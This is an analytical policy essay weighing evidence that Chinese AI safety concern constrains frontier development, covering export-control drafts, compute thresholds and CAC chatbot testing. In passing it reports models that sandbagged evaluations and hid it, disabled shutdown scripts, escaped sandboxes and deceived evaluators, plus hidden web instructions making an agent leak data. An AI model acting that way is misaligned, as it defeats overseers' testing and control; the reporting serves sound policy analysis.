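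CnAISDA's members include Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT. The most surprising member is the China Center for Information Industry Development, a body under the industry ministry that coordinates more than 20 organisations, including the semiconductor association. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support or represent development interests. Canada, France and India also chose a network structure, so the choice is not in itself a sign of weak commitment. It also meant the government did not have to choose among rival institutions.

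Several CnAISDA members do test models. Some tests are about China's national image, and others check whether a model can give advice on making dangerous chemicals. But the members were doing this work before they joined, and the quality of the tests is sometimes unclear, so CnAISDA's creation added little evidence of constraint in 2025. Singer and colleagues thought it was most likely to matter if its members gained influence with regulators, which may have happened since.

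As an early check, they also proposed watching how seriously top leaders engaged with frontier safety at the July 2025 World AI Conference, and whether concrete commitments followed. At the conference, Premier Li Qiang called for a global governance framework "as soon as possible", and China proposed a new international organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. It launched in Shanghai a year later with 29 founding members. According to Xinhua, its purpose is to help developing countries speed up their AI development, so it fails Sheehan's test on mission alone.

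Less evidence is available about CnAISDA itself after 2025. MIRI updated its memo in October 2026 and still counted CnAISDA as a promising signal, but it based this on the leaders' views and the organisation's statement of purpose. The memo mentions no new staff, budget or testing role. That omission is weak evidence of stagnation, since MIRI was collecting statements and had no particular reason to track budgets.

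### How much the words are worth

MIRI argues in a memo that China has consistently signalled willingness to engage on global AI governance since at least 2017. In 2023 China's UN ambassador told the Security Council that humanity must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments". In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned in Davos that reckless competition between countries would bring a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. Officials of different ranks have made such statements for years, and the wording has become more specific.

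The memo could have made a stronger case. It quotes eight official statements and documents, seven of them from international meetings or diplomatic texts. The eighth is a framework from the standards committee TC260. The memo leaves out the Third Plenum decision and the Politburo session, and the *Qiushi* article was published after the memo. Those three are better evidence because they were mainly for party members and officials at home, whom China has no diplomatic reason to impress.

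Singer and colleagues are sceptical in a careful way. They trace the government's backing for CnAISDA mainly to diplomacy, and think that CnAISDA's leaders are sincerely worried but that the government's immediate priority at home was growth. The new international organisation and the training places for developing countries fit that account well, as does the way security officials rank the dangers. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published a list of six AI risks, the first of which was the threat to China's political, institutional and ideological security (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). The models he named when he discussed hacking were American.

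Diplomacy does not explain everything, however, because China could have joined global discussions without telling party members that AI might threaten human survival. Both views can also be true, since some officials can be sincerely afraid while others see a diplomatic opportunity. MIRI's claim is about willingness to cooperate abroad, so even if it is entirely right, Chinese developers could still be releasing whatever they like.

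Statements are better evidence of what officials might do after a disaster. Singer and colleagues expect that a major incident could quickly turn attention from promoting innovation to managing risk. Ministries could then cite Xi's own words to support new limits.

The four texts overlap heavily, so counting each as independent evidence of constraint today would overstate their weight. Xi's list of monitoring, warning and emergency systems appears in the 2025 readout, in the 2026 speech and, in almost identical words, in the commentaries by 新华社 and 钟. Officials and state media repeat a leader's phrases because they are the leader's. Suppose that each text has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which is weak. Counting all four as one observation would take a reader who began at 20% to only 27%. Counting the *Qiushi* article separately, because it went further than anything comparable before it, gives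 36%. Treating all four as independent would give a combined ratio of about 5, on the border of what counts as strong, and take the reader to 56%.

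## Licences tied to training compute

A government could act on warnings about AI by requiring a licence for the largest training runs. A developer would estimate a planned model's training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) needed to train it. If the estimate exceeded a threshold, the developer would need permission before starting. Officials could refuse permission or make it conditional on tests during training, better protection for the weights or a promise not to publish them.

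China does not have a licence tied to training compute. Neither do the United States and the European Union, so this is only weak evidence that Chinese officials are relaxed about frontier risks. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and its developer must then assess those risks and report serious incidents. California uses 10^26 FLOP to decide which developers must publish safety frameworks. Both laws let companies train models of any size. In October 2026 China proposed its own compute threshold, but in a rule about exports.

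### Why regulators count operations

Regulators would prefer to measure danger directly, but nobody can test a model before it exists. Compute is a usable substitute because developers can calculate it in advance and more compute produces more capable models on average. A high threshold also limits the burden to a few companies. At 40% efficiency, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 29,000 Nvidia H100 chips 100 days, which is far beyond most universities and startups.

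The usual estimate for a language model is:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a chunk of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. For each token, each parameter is used in about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more when training corrects the error. Many large models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only some of the parameters, called the active parameters, are used for each token. The rest add almost nothing to the number of operations.

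A fixed compute threshold becomes laxer over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Distillation lets a company copy some of a stronger model's skill without using as much compute as the original required. Developers can also improve a finished model without adding to its training compute, by giving it better tools or more time to reason. Training compute is an especially poor guide to biological risk, since a small model trained on genetic sequences could be more useful to someone designing a pathogen than a much larger chatbot.

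### The talks behind the export draft

Chinese officials began closed-door talks in June 2026 about restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026), the commerce ministry led the talks, the state planning agency took part, and the companies involved included Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

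RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report of 7 July, reports that the restrictions could cover both open and closed weights. Officials might also restrict funding for AI startups and make it an offence under the National Security Law to steal or leak Chinese model technology. Two weeks later the Financial Times reported that regulators were consulting chip companies too, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026).

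Nearly all of these options concern foreign access to the technology. None would stop a company from training a dangerous model or offering it to Chinese customers. The choice of ministry also suggests a focus on foreign access, since the CAC would be the natural lead for a rule about dangerous models at home. US policy was probably an influence too. RANE notes that on 12 June the US Commerce Department had imposed export controls that blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5.

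### Announcement No. 48

On 16 October the commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and the science ministry published a draft revision of China's export catalogue, which lists technologies that companies may export only with a licence or not at all. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), or Announcement No. 48, proposes adding 40 technologies. Of these, 23 are in AI, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing, 12 are in solar power and five are in biomedicine.

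The draft's thresholds for restricted model weights include 10^26 FLOP of training compute and 2 trillion parameters. The same compute figure appeared in a January 2025 American export rule, which covered only closed weights. The Trump administration dropped that rule in May 2025.

Two other items concern dangerous abilities rather than size. The ministry described them in its answers to reporters, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). Companies could not export technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and they would need a licence to export technology for AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities.

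For a restricted model, a great deal depends on how it leaves the country. The table follows the ministry's explanation in Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026).

| How foreigners get the technology | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| It is already public, through open source or academic papers | No control |
| They use the model through an API, website, app or online software service | No control |
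| They run a lightweight version on their own device | No control |
| The developer publishes it as open source | Automatic licence |
| The developer runs it on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence available |
| The developer installs it on other servers abroad | Ordinary licence |

For example, if Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, a closed-weight model with 2.4 trillion parameters, were restricted because of its size alone, Alibaba could still sell access to it worldwide through an API. It could expect an automatic licence to run the model in an Alibaba data centre in Singapore, but would need an ordinary licence to install it on a foreign bank's own servers. If Alibaba published the weights, the licence would also be automatic. The ministry calls automatic licensing 即报即出, roughly "file and export".

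The catalogue is still a draft, but since the day of the announcement, companies have had to register with MOFCOM before exporting any of the listed technologies, even if the deal is already under way. This requirement lasts until the final catalogue comes into force. It applies when a company transfers ownership abroad, licenses technology for use abroad or comes under foreign control, and MOFCOM can add other cases. The company must identify itself and the recipient, and give the destination, the technology, its intended use and the expected value of the deal.

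Registration does not seem to have delayed open releases for long. On 22 October, six days after the announcement, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster reported that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered. According to *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026), their registration covered releasing models openly and licensing them for use overseas. A week later, Concordia AI's newsletter summed up the draft as "not the end of open weight".

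The public comment period closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have issued a final catalogue since. It is too early to draw conclusions from this, because they took about a year to finalise the revision they proposed in December 2022 and about six months to finalise the one they proposed in January 2025. The registration duty continues in the meantime.

### Which Chinese models cross the thresholds

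Z.ai's GLM-5 is a useful test of the compute threshold because the company has published both numbers used in the formula. The model has 40 billion active parameters, and Z.ai trained it on 28.5 trillion tokens.

6 × (40 × 10^9) × (28.5 × 10^12) ≈ 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP

GLM-5's estimated training compute is about one-fifteenth of the 10^26 threshold. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, about 2,000 H100s could complete the training in 100 days. The estimate leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows the main training run, but even if that doubled the total, GLM-5 would be at about one-seventh of the threshold. To reach the threshold without enlarging the model, Z.ai would have had to train it on about 417 trillion tokens.

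GLM-5 also shows that compute can be a poor proxy for dangerous capability. RANE reported that GLM-5.2, a later model in the same family, was almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software vulnerabilities. American and British government testers have rated Chinese models' offensive cyber abilities much lower. But if RANE is roughly right, a developer can approach the frontier in one dangerous skill with a small fraction of the compute that the draft treats as worrying.

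The 2-trillion-parameter threshold covers a different set of models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to People's Daily's *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026), and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 has 3.5 trillion, according to TMTPost's *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里*. Both exceed the threshold, as do Qwen4-Max and the flagship that Z.ai plans for December. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash falls below it, with 552 billion parameters.

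A model can be well above the parameter threshold but well below the compute threshold, because inactive parameters count towards size but not compute. Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in 2025, used about 3% of its parameters for each token. If K3 used the same share and Moonshot trained it on 30 trillion tokens (both illustrative guesses), its training would have taken about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, a sixth of the 10^26 threshold. K3 would need to use a fifth of its parameters for each token to reach the threshold with that much data.

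The draft covers several of China's largest current models if meeting one threshold is enough, but it may cover none of them if a model must meet both. The weights of Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 are exempt either way because they are already public.

Developers can also keep parameter count under a threshold more easily than compute. A developer could avoid the rule by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters and using more of them for each token, with little loss in performance. A cluster of new Chinese models just under 2 trillion parameters would be evidence that the threshold was affecting designs. No such cluster has appeared so far, and developers have little reason to avoid the rule because open releases get licences automatically.

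### Preventing misuse or keeping technology in China

The ministry gave safety reasons for the AI items. Its spokesperson said that AI-generated malicious code could be used against critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems, and could threaten "the common security of humanity" if non-state or malicious groups obtained it. Large-scale help with cyberattacks is a frontier risk, so this part of the draft passes the relevance test. The spokesperson also spoke of keeping AI under human control. The biomedical list includes pathogen-related technology.

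Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) says one aim of the revision is to prevent "the risk of losing control over technologies and their improper proliferation". This aim applies to the whole list, including solar panels, so "losing control" most likely refers to China losing control of its technology rather than operators losing control of an AI system.

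Most of the draft makes better sense as an attempt to keep valuable technology in China. The solar items include engineering for polysilicon production lines with a capacity of at least 30,000 tonnes a year, which is valuable to industry but not dangerous. The ministry also promised to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. That fits the aim of protecting a lead better than the aim of preventing harm, because a tool for writing malicious code can still do damage after a better one appears.

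Analysts quoted in the state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) similarly said that updating the catalogue was necessary to protect national security and prevent "the outflow of core technologies". The newspaper also listed some of the proposed bans, which cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of agents that serve national defence and core government work. The concern in those cases is that foreigners will learn Chinese secrets, regardless of what the model can do. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also links the draft to competition with Washington.

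The draft treats open releases, the riskiest route for misuse, more leniently than an installation for one identified foreign customer, and this is still the best evidence about its motive. The exemption for APIs could be meant to prevent misuse or to keep the technology secret, since a company that runs its own model can both watch for abuse and protect its weights.

The draft binds companies, because exporting restricted technology without a licence is illegal, and they could lose some foreign deals. But the burden falls on foreign sales. Companies can continue training runs, internal use and domestic releases as before, and Chinese hackers keep their access. A government that cared only about keeping its technology would probably have written almost the same text, perhaps with less about humanity, so the draft is only very weak evidence that safety concern constrains development.

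The export rule could still become more important. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke argued that Beijing was making clear that it could shut off the supply of open models, though it was not doing so. The ministries already require developers to register, so they would only need to stop granting some licences automatically. A developer that could not export its weights could hardly post them on the open internet, so Chinese users would lose access too. If officials refused a licence because a model could help with cyberattacks or pathogens, the rule would become a real constraint on open releases.

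### The scholars' draft laws

A national AI law would be an obvious way to require licences inside China. The National People's Congress, China's legislature, put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes that no official draft has appeared. Three groups of legal scholars have published drafts, which have no legal force.

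The model law from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences comes closest to a licence. Its first version, published in 2023, proposed a "negative list" of AI products and services that would need a government permit, while everything else would only have to register. The draft based the list on possible harm to national security, the public and individuals, and did not tie it to an amount of compute.

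The 2024 draft by scholars at the China University of Political Science and Law comes closest to setting a compute threshold. It would put extra duties, such as risk assessments, on developers of "critical AI". That category includes foundation models above a certain level of computing power, parameters or use, but the draft leaves regulators to set that level. Combining this category with the academy's permit would produce something very like a compute licence, so the idea has some basis in Chinese legal thinking.

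Scholars at Nanjing University published the third draft in April 2026. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes it as a 13-page "basic law", less than half the length of the other two. The draft sorts AI by risk. Article 25 prohibits uses including terrorism, harm to national security and large-scale unlawful surveillance. Article 26 defines high-risk activities mostly by where people use AI, such as courts, hospitals or critical infrastructure.

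One part of Article 26 covers AI that could trigger systemic risk because it can spread content on a large scale or across borders, make decisions automatically, generate synthetic media or mobilise the public. A frontier model might well qualify, but the list is mainly about the spread of information and its effects on society. It leaves out weapons and models that resist their operators, and Concordia AI's account of the draft includes no compute threshold or licence to train. The lead author, Chen Kun, has argued for a separate law on risk regulation, where a compute threshold and a training licence would fit better.

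These proposals are unlikely to become law soon. Concordia AI noted two state media articles from April 2026, which argued that conditions were "not ripe" for a unified AI law and that a systematic one was "not advisable" because it would be too rigid for a fast-moving technology. The scholars' drafts are therefore better evidence of the ideas available to officials than of what officials intend.

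### What a real licence would say

To earn the "strong" grade, a rule would have to require developers in China to get approval before starting a training run above a stated size, whether or not they planned to sell the model abroad. It would also have to let officials refuse or stop the run because of frontier risks. For example, it might require developers to show that they could detect dangerous biological or cyber abilities during training and keep the weights secure. A rule that covered only data sources, political content or foreign ownership would not qualify, even if it had a compute threshold.

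Under China's Administrative Licensing Law, creating a new licence takes a law, or a regulation or decision from the State Council, China's cabinet. A ministry cannot do it through its own rules. A formal training licence would therefore need support well above the CAC, making it more convincing evidence of concern among China's leaders. The CAC could try to get a similar result through registration, as it has with generative AI services. Registration would count as a constraint if officials used it to hold up a training run, but would be weak evidence if companies only had to report their plans.

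China might also regulate the release of weights but not training. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models* suggests that the government may introduce tiered governance (分级管理) to balance the security risks of open models against their benefits. This would be a strong sign of safety concern if dangerous-capability tests determined which models were in the top tier and developers had to keep those models closed both at home and abroad. But restrictions on release would come too late to prevent an accident during training or internal use.

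Finally, the threshold would have to be low enough to cover models that Chinese developers are already training. At 10^26 FLOP, Z.ai would not have needed a domestic licence to train GLM-5. At 10^25 FLOP, the EU's figure, GLM-5 would still have been exempt, but Kimi K3 would probably have needed a licence. A high threshold could be a serious precaution against future models, but it would not constrain Chinese developers until their training runs reached it.

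## Compulsory testing before release

China tests generative models before the public can use them, and a company cannot launch a model that fails. The tests come much later in development than a training licence would, and officials designed them to control what chatbots tell people rather than to find dangerous abilities.

### How a chatbot gets permission to launch

The Interim Measures, in force since August 2023, require testing of services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers any general-purpose chatbot offered to the public in mainland China. A provider goes through five steps.

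1. The provider assesses its own service against a standard from TC260, or hires someone to do so, and writes a report.
2. It sends the report to the CAC's office in its province, along with its terms of service, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. Provincial officials read the file and put their own questions to the model through a test account.
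4. If they are satisfied, they pass the case to the CAC in Beijing, which decides.
5. The CAC gives the service a filing number and adds it to a public list. The provider can then launch.

A company that builds an app on somebody else's registered model has a shorter route, through the provincial office alone.

The process is called 备案, or "filing", which normally means informing the authorities rather than asking their permission. But a chatbot can't launch without a filing number, so the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can refuse by withholding the number or by sending the file back with more questions. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that CAC officials were testing models from ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and others. An employee of a company in Hangzhou told the newspaper that the company had failed the first time, for reasons that weren't clear, and that the process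 took months. The officials were checking for political content, so even a delay of months doesn't show that concern about frontier risks is constraining development.

Under the Interim Measures, regulators including the CAC can inspect a service after launch, ask where its training data came from, and suspend it if the provider refuses to correct a problem.

### The pass marks

The current standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025 and kept most of the tests in a document that TC260 issued in February 2024. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, so it is officially voluntary, but it is close to binding in practice because officials expect the self-assessment to follow it.

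| What the provider checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, scanned by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions that the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions that the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

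The last test is meant to stop developers from passing by making their chatbots refuse anything that sounds political. Its questions cover subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, and officials want the model to answer them in a way they consider correct.

"Acceptable" means free of 31 listed risks. Eight are violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting subversion of the state, undermining national unity, or spreading obscenity or false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination. The others concern commercial misconduct, other people's rights (including privacy and reputation), and unreliable answers in specialised services such as medical advice. The questions a model should refuse need to cover only the first two groups.

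None of the 31 risks involves a dangerous capability. The closest is the promotion of terrorism, which concerns what a model advocates rather than what it can help someone do. An October 2023 draft of the 2024 document did tell providers to watch for AI that could deceive people or copy itself, and for the use of models to write malware or make biological and chemical weapons, but it included no test for any of these.

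In a November 2025 report, summarised in issue 24 of AI Safety in China, CAICT described the same pattern in Chinese testing more widely. It found that Chinese and foreign benchmarks use similar methods but cover different subjects. Foreign ones tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones concentrate on whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values.

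### Turning the machinery towards frontier risks

The case for optimism is that China has already built the difficult administrative parts of a testing regime. Developers are used to preparing files, provincial officials are used to questioning models, and the CAC can stop a launch. Issue 23 of *AI Safety in China* similarly predicts that TC260's guidelines on AI emergencies will build institutional capacity that could later be used for frontier risks.

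The legal change would also be small. The State Council or the legislature would have to create a licence to train, but the Interim Measures already require a safety assessment and leave the details to other documents. TC260 could revise its standard to add a 32nd risk, such as help with making pathogens. Officials could start even sooner by asking models about pathogens during step three.

But a new category alone would achieve little, because the existing pass marks would be far too lenient. Suppose that TC260 added pathogens as an eighteenth group of questions that a model should refuse, with an equal share of the 300. That would be about 17 questions. A 95% pass mark allows 15 failures across the whole set, so a model could answer 15 of the 17 pathogen questions and still pass if it refused everything else. A 95% mark for pathogens alone would still be weak. If each rephrased request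 had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would get at least one answer with a probability of

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

For a political question, one bad answer in 20 may embarrass the company. For a pathogen, one good answer may be enough.

Testing what a model can do also requires a different kind of test from testing what it will say. Content tests give a model credit for refusing. In a dangerous-capability test, a refusal is very little use to the examiner, because a user may find a way round it. Testers therefore try to defeat the safeguards, give the model software tools, and measure how far it gets with a real task, such as breaking into a computer network built for the purpose. This takes specialists and can take weeks, so a provincial official with a test account and a list of questions can't do it.

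TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes models that detected that they were being evaluated, deliberately performed worse and concealed it. It warns that such behaviour challenges the validity of safety testing. A developer's report to the CAC could therefore be misleading even if the developer assessed itself in good faith.

Some Chinese organizations can run better tests. CAICT has tested 15 open-source coding models for, among other things, whether they will write malware, and Shanghai AI Lab has built a benchmark for attacks across several connected computers. To use such tests, the regulator would have to hand much of the examination to outside specialists, then decide what to do with a model that is too capable, rather than one that produces forbidden content.

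### Frontier risks enter the voluntary documents

Since 2024, officials have written a great deal about frontier risks, nearly all of it in documents that are not binding on developers. The table gives the status of each measure.

| Measure | Date | Status | Frontier risks covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 | September 2024, 2025, 2026 | Voluntary | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control |
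| Emergency-response guidelines | September 2025 | Voluntary | Cyberattacks, briefly |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | October 2025 | Binding law, no new duties for developers | None by name |
| CAICT Safety Benchmark 2.0 | February 2026 | Voluntary | Deception, loss of control, dangerous misuse |
| Guidelines on AI agents | May 2026 | Official guidance, no set level | Operational loss of control |
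| Industry ministry's benchmark | Under construction from July 2026 | No duty to pass it so far | Stated concerns were data leaks and hallucinations |

TC260 published the first framework on 9 September 2024 to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative, according to *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), a document from SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards. Among many other things, the framework mentioned the danger that AI could make biological and chemical weapons easier to build, and the possibility that people could lose control of advanced systems.

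Version 2.0 followed a year later. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw in this version growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control. Version 2.0 also introduced five levels of risk, from "low" to "extremely serious" (SESEC, *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*). A system's level depends on where people use it, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. These levels would let regulators reserve the heaviest tests for the most dangerous models. But how widely people use a model is a poor guide to weapons risks, since a model with very few users is still dangerous if one of them wants to make a pathogen.

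Version 3.0 came out on 14 September 2026. According to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 drafted it under the CAC's guidance, with help from the CAC's technical centre, research institutes and companies. The preface warns that AI has begun to improve itself, and that humans might be unable to foresee or control the speed and direction of its progress. One of the five guiding principles now includes preventing loss of control. The risk list covers models that break rules to reach a goal, acquire permissions without authority, deceive their evaluators or refuse instructions. One passage describes models that disabled the script meant to shut them down, and others that escaped an isolated environment and broke into real systems outside it, apparently a reference to July's accident at OpenAI.

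TC260 also acknowledges the problem with open weights, and criticises closed models because outsiders can't easily check how their safeguards work.

Other passages show the drafters' priorities. They call innovation and development the first priority of AI governance. On catastrophic risks, they propose to "actively research" guidelines that everyone could agree on, which implies that none exist yet. Their list of risks built into AI technology includes foreign countries cutting off the supply of chips and software. A developer could address that risk by buying Chinese chips, without changing how dangerous its models are.

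Framework 3.0 has modest legal weight. 文禹衡 (Wen Yuheng), a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told the state broadcaster that it was not mandatory but that regulators could use it as a ruler to measure companies, according to 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). There is a precedent in the content-testing standard, which is also voluntary but which developers can't really ignore, because officials can apply it at registration and withhold permission to launch. Framework 3.0 has no equivalent registration process.

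On 15 September a reporter asked the foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, how China assessed the risk that people could use AI to make biological weapons. Guo cited the framework released the previous day and China's general efforts to improve its laws and rules, according to the reply published by the financial news outlet Yicai. Guo did not mention any test, which would have been the obvious thing to mention if developers had to pass one for biological risk.

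### The regulator's warning

On 1 September, two weeks before the framework appeared, Wang Lihong, a deputy director of the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, told reporters that AI posed five main kinds of safety risk. 光明网's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) lists them. The second was that leaps in models' abilities were overturning established approaches to security. Wang said that some frontier models had become much better at finding software flaws and that several technology giants had reported models getting out of control. Wang also said the risk of "extreme loss of control" called for a high degree of vigilance.

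Wang's remark is more significant than a similar one from a diplomat because the CAC can refuse a launch. Wang also made it at a press conference for a domestic cybersecurity campaign, where the main purpose was not to impress foreigners.

The part on biology was weaker. Concordia AI put biology in a headline alongside loss of control, but Wang said that AI makes it easier to enter biology, genetics and other ethically sensitive fields, which could lead to breaches of research ethics. Such a breach could be making a pathogen, but it could equally be a careless gene-editing experiment. Wang listed this risk among other misuses, including harmful online content and lost jobs.

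Wang's last item was "technological hegemony", which included the complaint that certain countries publish untrue test reports on AI models to smear other countries' technology. Officials who believe this will probably want Chinese institutions to do any compulsory testing, and may be slow to accept a foreign finding that a Chinese model is dangerous.

Two weeks later, another CAC official, 王志伟 (Wang Zhiwei) of the regulator's data and technology centre, said that compliance testing needed improvement. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) reports that he named three urgent gaps: contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components, and the strength of a model's safeguards. The third could lead towards frontier risks, because testing safeguards properly means trying to extract dangerous help. But all three concern whether a product is sound, not how much harm the underlying model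 could do without its safeguards.

In the same report, a researcher at a CAC-affiliated institute described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks. Applying this system to dangerous capabilities would address one weakness of registration, its heavy reliance on the developer's own report.

### The bodies that could write and run a test

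If TC260 does add frontier risks to its standards, the work will probably fall to WG9, a working group it set up on 20 March 2026. AI safety had previously shared a working group with quantum computing and other new technologies. Issue 26 of AI Safety in China lists Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, as chair, with vice-chairs from CAICT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, a police ministry research institute and a state centre that evaluates information technology security. Unlike CnAISDA, WG9 gives its members a formal way to put their expertise into a document that regulators use.

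At the first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to explore recognising one another's test results. The six priorities that TC260 published four days later were more ordinary, and included companion chatbots, the classification of AI applications, data protection, agents and safeguards ("guardrails"). Work on agents and safeguards may well involve frontier risks, but none of the six priorities was a test of dangerous capabilities.

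CAICT has gone further on paper with its Safety Benchmark 2.0, released on 10 February 2026, which has a frontier safety category covering self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. The benchmark widened CAICT's scope again after its published results had narrowed in 2025. The first results of 2026 covered agents that run on a user's own device, many of which could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. AI Safety in China notes that the categories announced for the first half of the year still covered only part of the new benchmark.

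A poor score on CAICT's benchmark does not stop a company from launching its model, and it is unlikely to harm the company's reputation because CAICT has usually published the scores without names. CAICT could help a regulator design a compulsory test, but its benchmark does not constrain anyone yet.

### Agents and emergencies

Officials can respond to a new kind of AI within weeks. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can control much of a user's computer, spread rapidly in China in early 2026. The industry ministry warned about it on 5 February through its vulnerability database. In mid-March, the national cybersecurity emergency team warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make the agent leak data. A week later, the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual". TC260 drafted a guide to installing, configuring and removing the software.

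Most of this advice was for people who install agents, and it dealt with leaks, faulty plug-ins and misinformation. The May 2026 guidelines came closer to frontier risks by naming operational loss of control. Framework 3.0 adds an appendix on managing the risks of agents. Neither document requires developers to show before launch that their agents stay within limits.

TC260's September 2025 emergency-response guidelines apply after something has gone wrong. They cover harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks on AI systems, and rank incidents in four levels. The top level includes AI misinformation on a scale that threatens national security. Under the guidelines, companies should have a response team, run drills, monitor their models, report serious incidents, and be ready to suspend the service or retrain the model. These measures would be useful if a model started helping people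 attack computer networks, and the guidelines list sharing hacking techniques as an example of harmful content. They don't mention pathogens or loss of control, and suspending a service doesn't affect downloaded copies of an open model.

The revised Cybersecurity Law is the only binding measure in the table, and it requires the least of developers. Article 20, in the law's chapter on support and promotion, commits the state to supporting AI research, supplying data and computing power, improving ethical rules and strengthening risk monitoring. A ministry could cite the article if it later writes a stricter rule.

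### How fast a binding rule can come

Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argued in September 2025 that the CAC had not rushed to issue new rules since those on generative AI, and was keeping its influence through TC260's yearly frameworks. At the time, this could have suggested that the regulator had lost interest in binding rules.

In late December 2025, the CAC published a draft rule on companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or a romantic partner. Officials worried about emotional dependence, suicide and the effects on children. The draft required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours of chatting, and to have a human take over when a user spoke of suicide. Providers would also have to submit a safety assessment when they launched a companion feature, and again when they reached a million registered users.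 The final rule, which bans AI partners for minors, followed within five months. The Interim Measures had taken about three months from draft to final text in 2023.

By contrast, China still has no binding test for weapons or loss of control almost 27 months after the first framework mentioned them, a delay that a slow legal system cannot explain.

Part of the difference is technical. Any company can add a two-hour reminder, and an inspector can easily check it, whereas experts still disagree about how to measure whether a chatbot gives real help to someone making a pathogen. Companion chatbots had also already been linked to harm to real people, while the worst frontier risks remain forecasts. Some delay would therefore be likely even if officials were seriously worried. It is harder to explain why they have not taken a simple first step, such as requiring the largest developers to run a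 cyberattack test and submit the results. CAICT already has much of what that would need. The most likely explanation is that officials take frontier risks seriously enough to study them but don't yet consider them urgent enough to risk slowing a launch.

### A five-part test

A compulsory test would be strong evidence of constraint if a single rule named dangerous capabilities, set a pass mark for them, applied before release, covered open weights, and allowed officials to refuse release. The rule needs all five features because a pass mark is useless if nobody can refuse a model that misses it, and a refusal achieves little if the developer can publish the weights anyway.

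| Condition | Registration (binding) | Framework 3.0 (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|
| Names dangerous capabilities | No | Yes |
| Sets a pass mark for them | No, only for content | None that binds |
| Applies before release | Yes, for public services | As advice |
| Covers open weights | No | Describes the risk |
| Allows refusal | Yes | No |

The current regime meets two of the five conditions, those on timing and refusal, both through registration. Framework 3.0 lists the dangers, but no rule links that list to registration.

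The widest gap in compulsory testing is for open-weight models. In late 2025 a group of Chinese experts published an article in *Science* on the country's AI rules. The group included staff from Alibaba and DeepSeek and the lead drafters of two proposals by scholars for an AI law. According to issue 23 of AI Safety in China, they wrote that the rules focus on providers of AI services and exempt research and the open-sourcing of models. They presented this as good for innovation, but also suggested "a more cautious approach" to frontier models because open ones could be misused.

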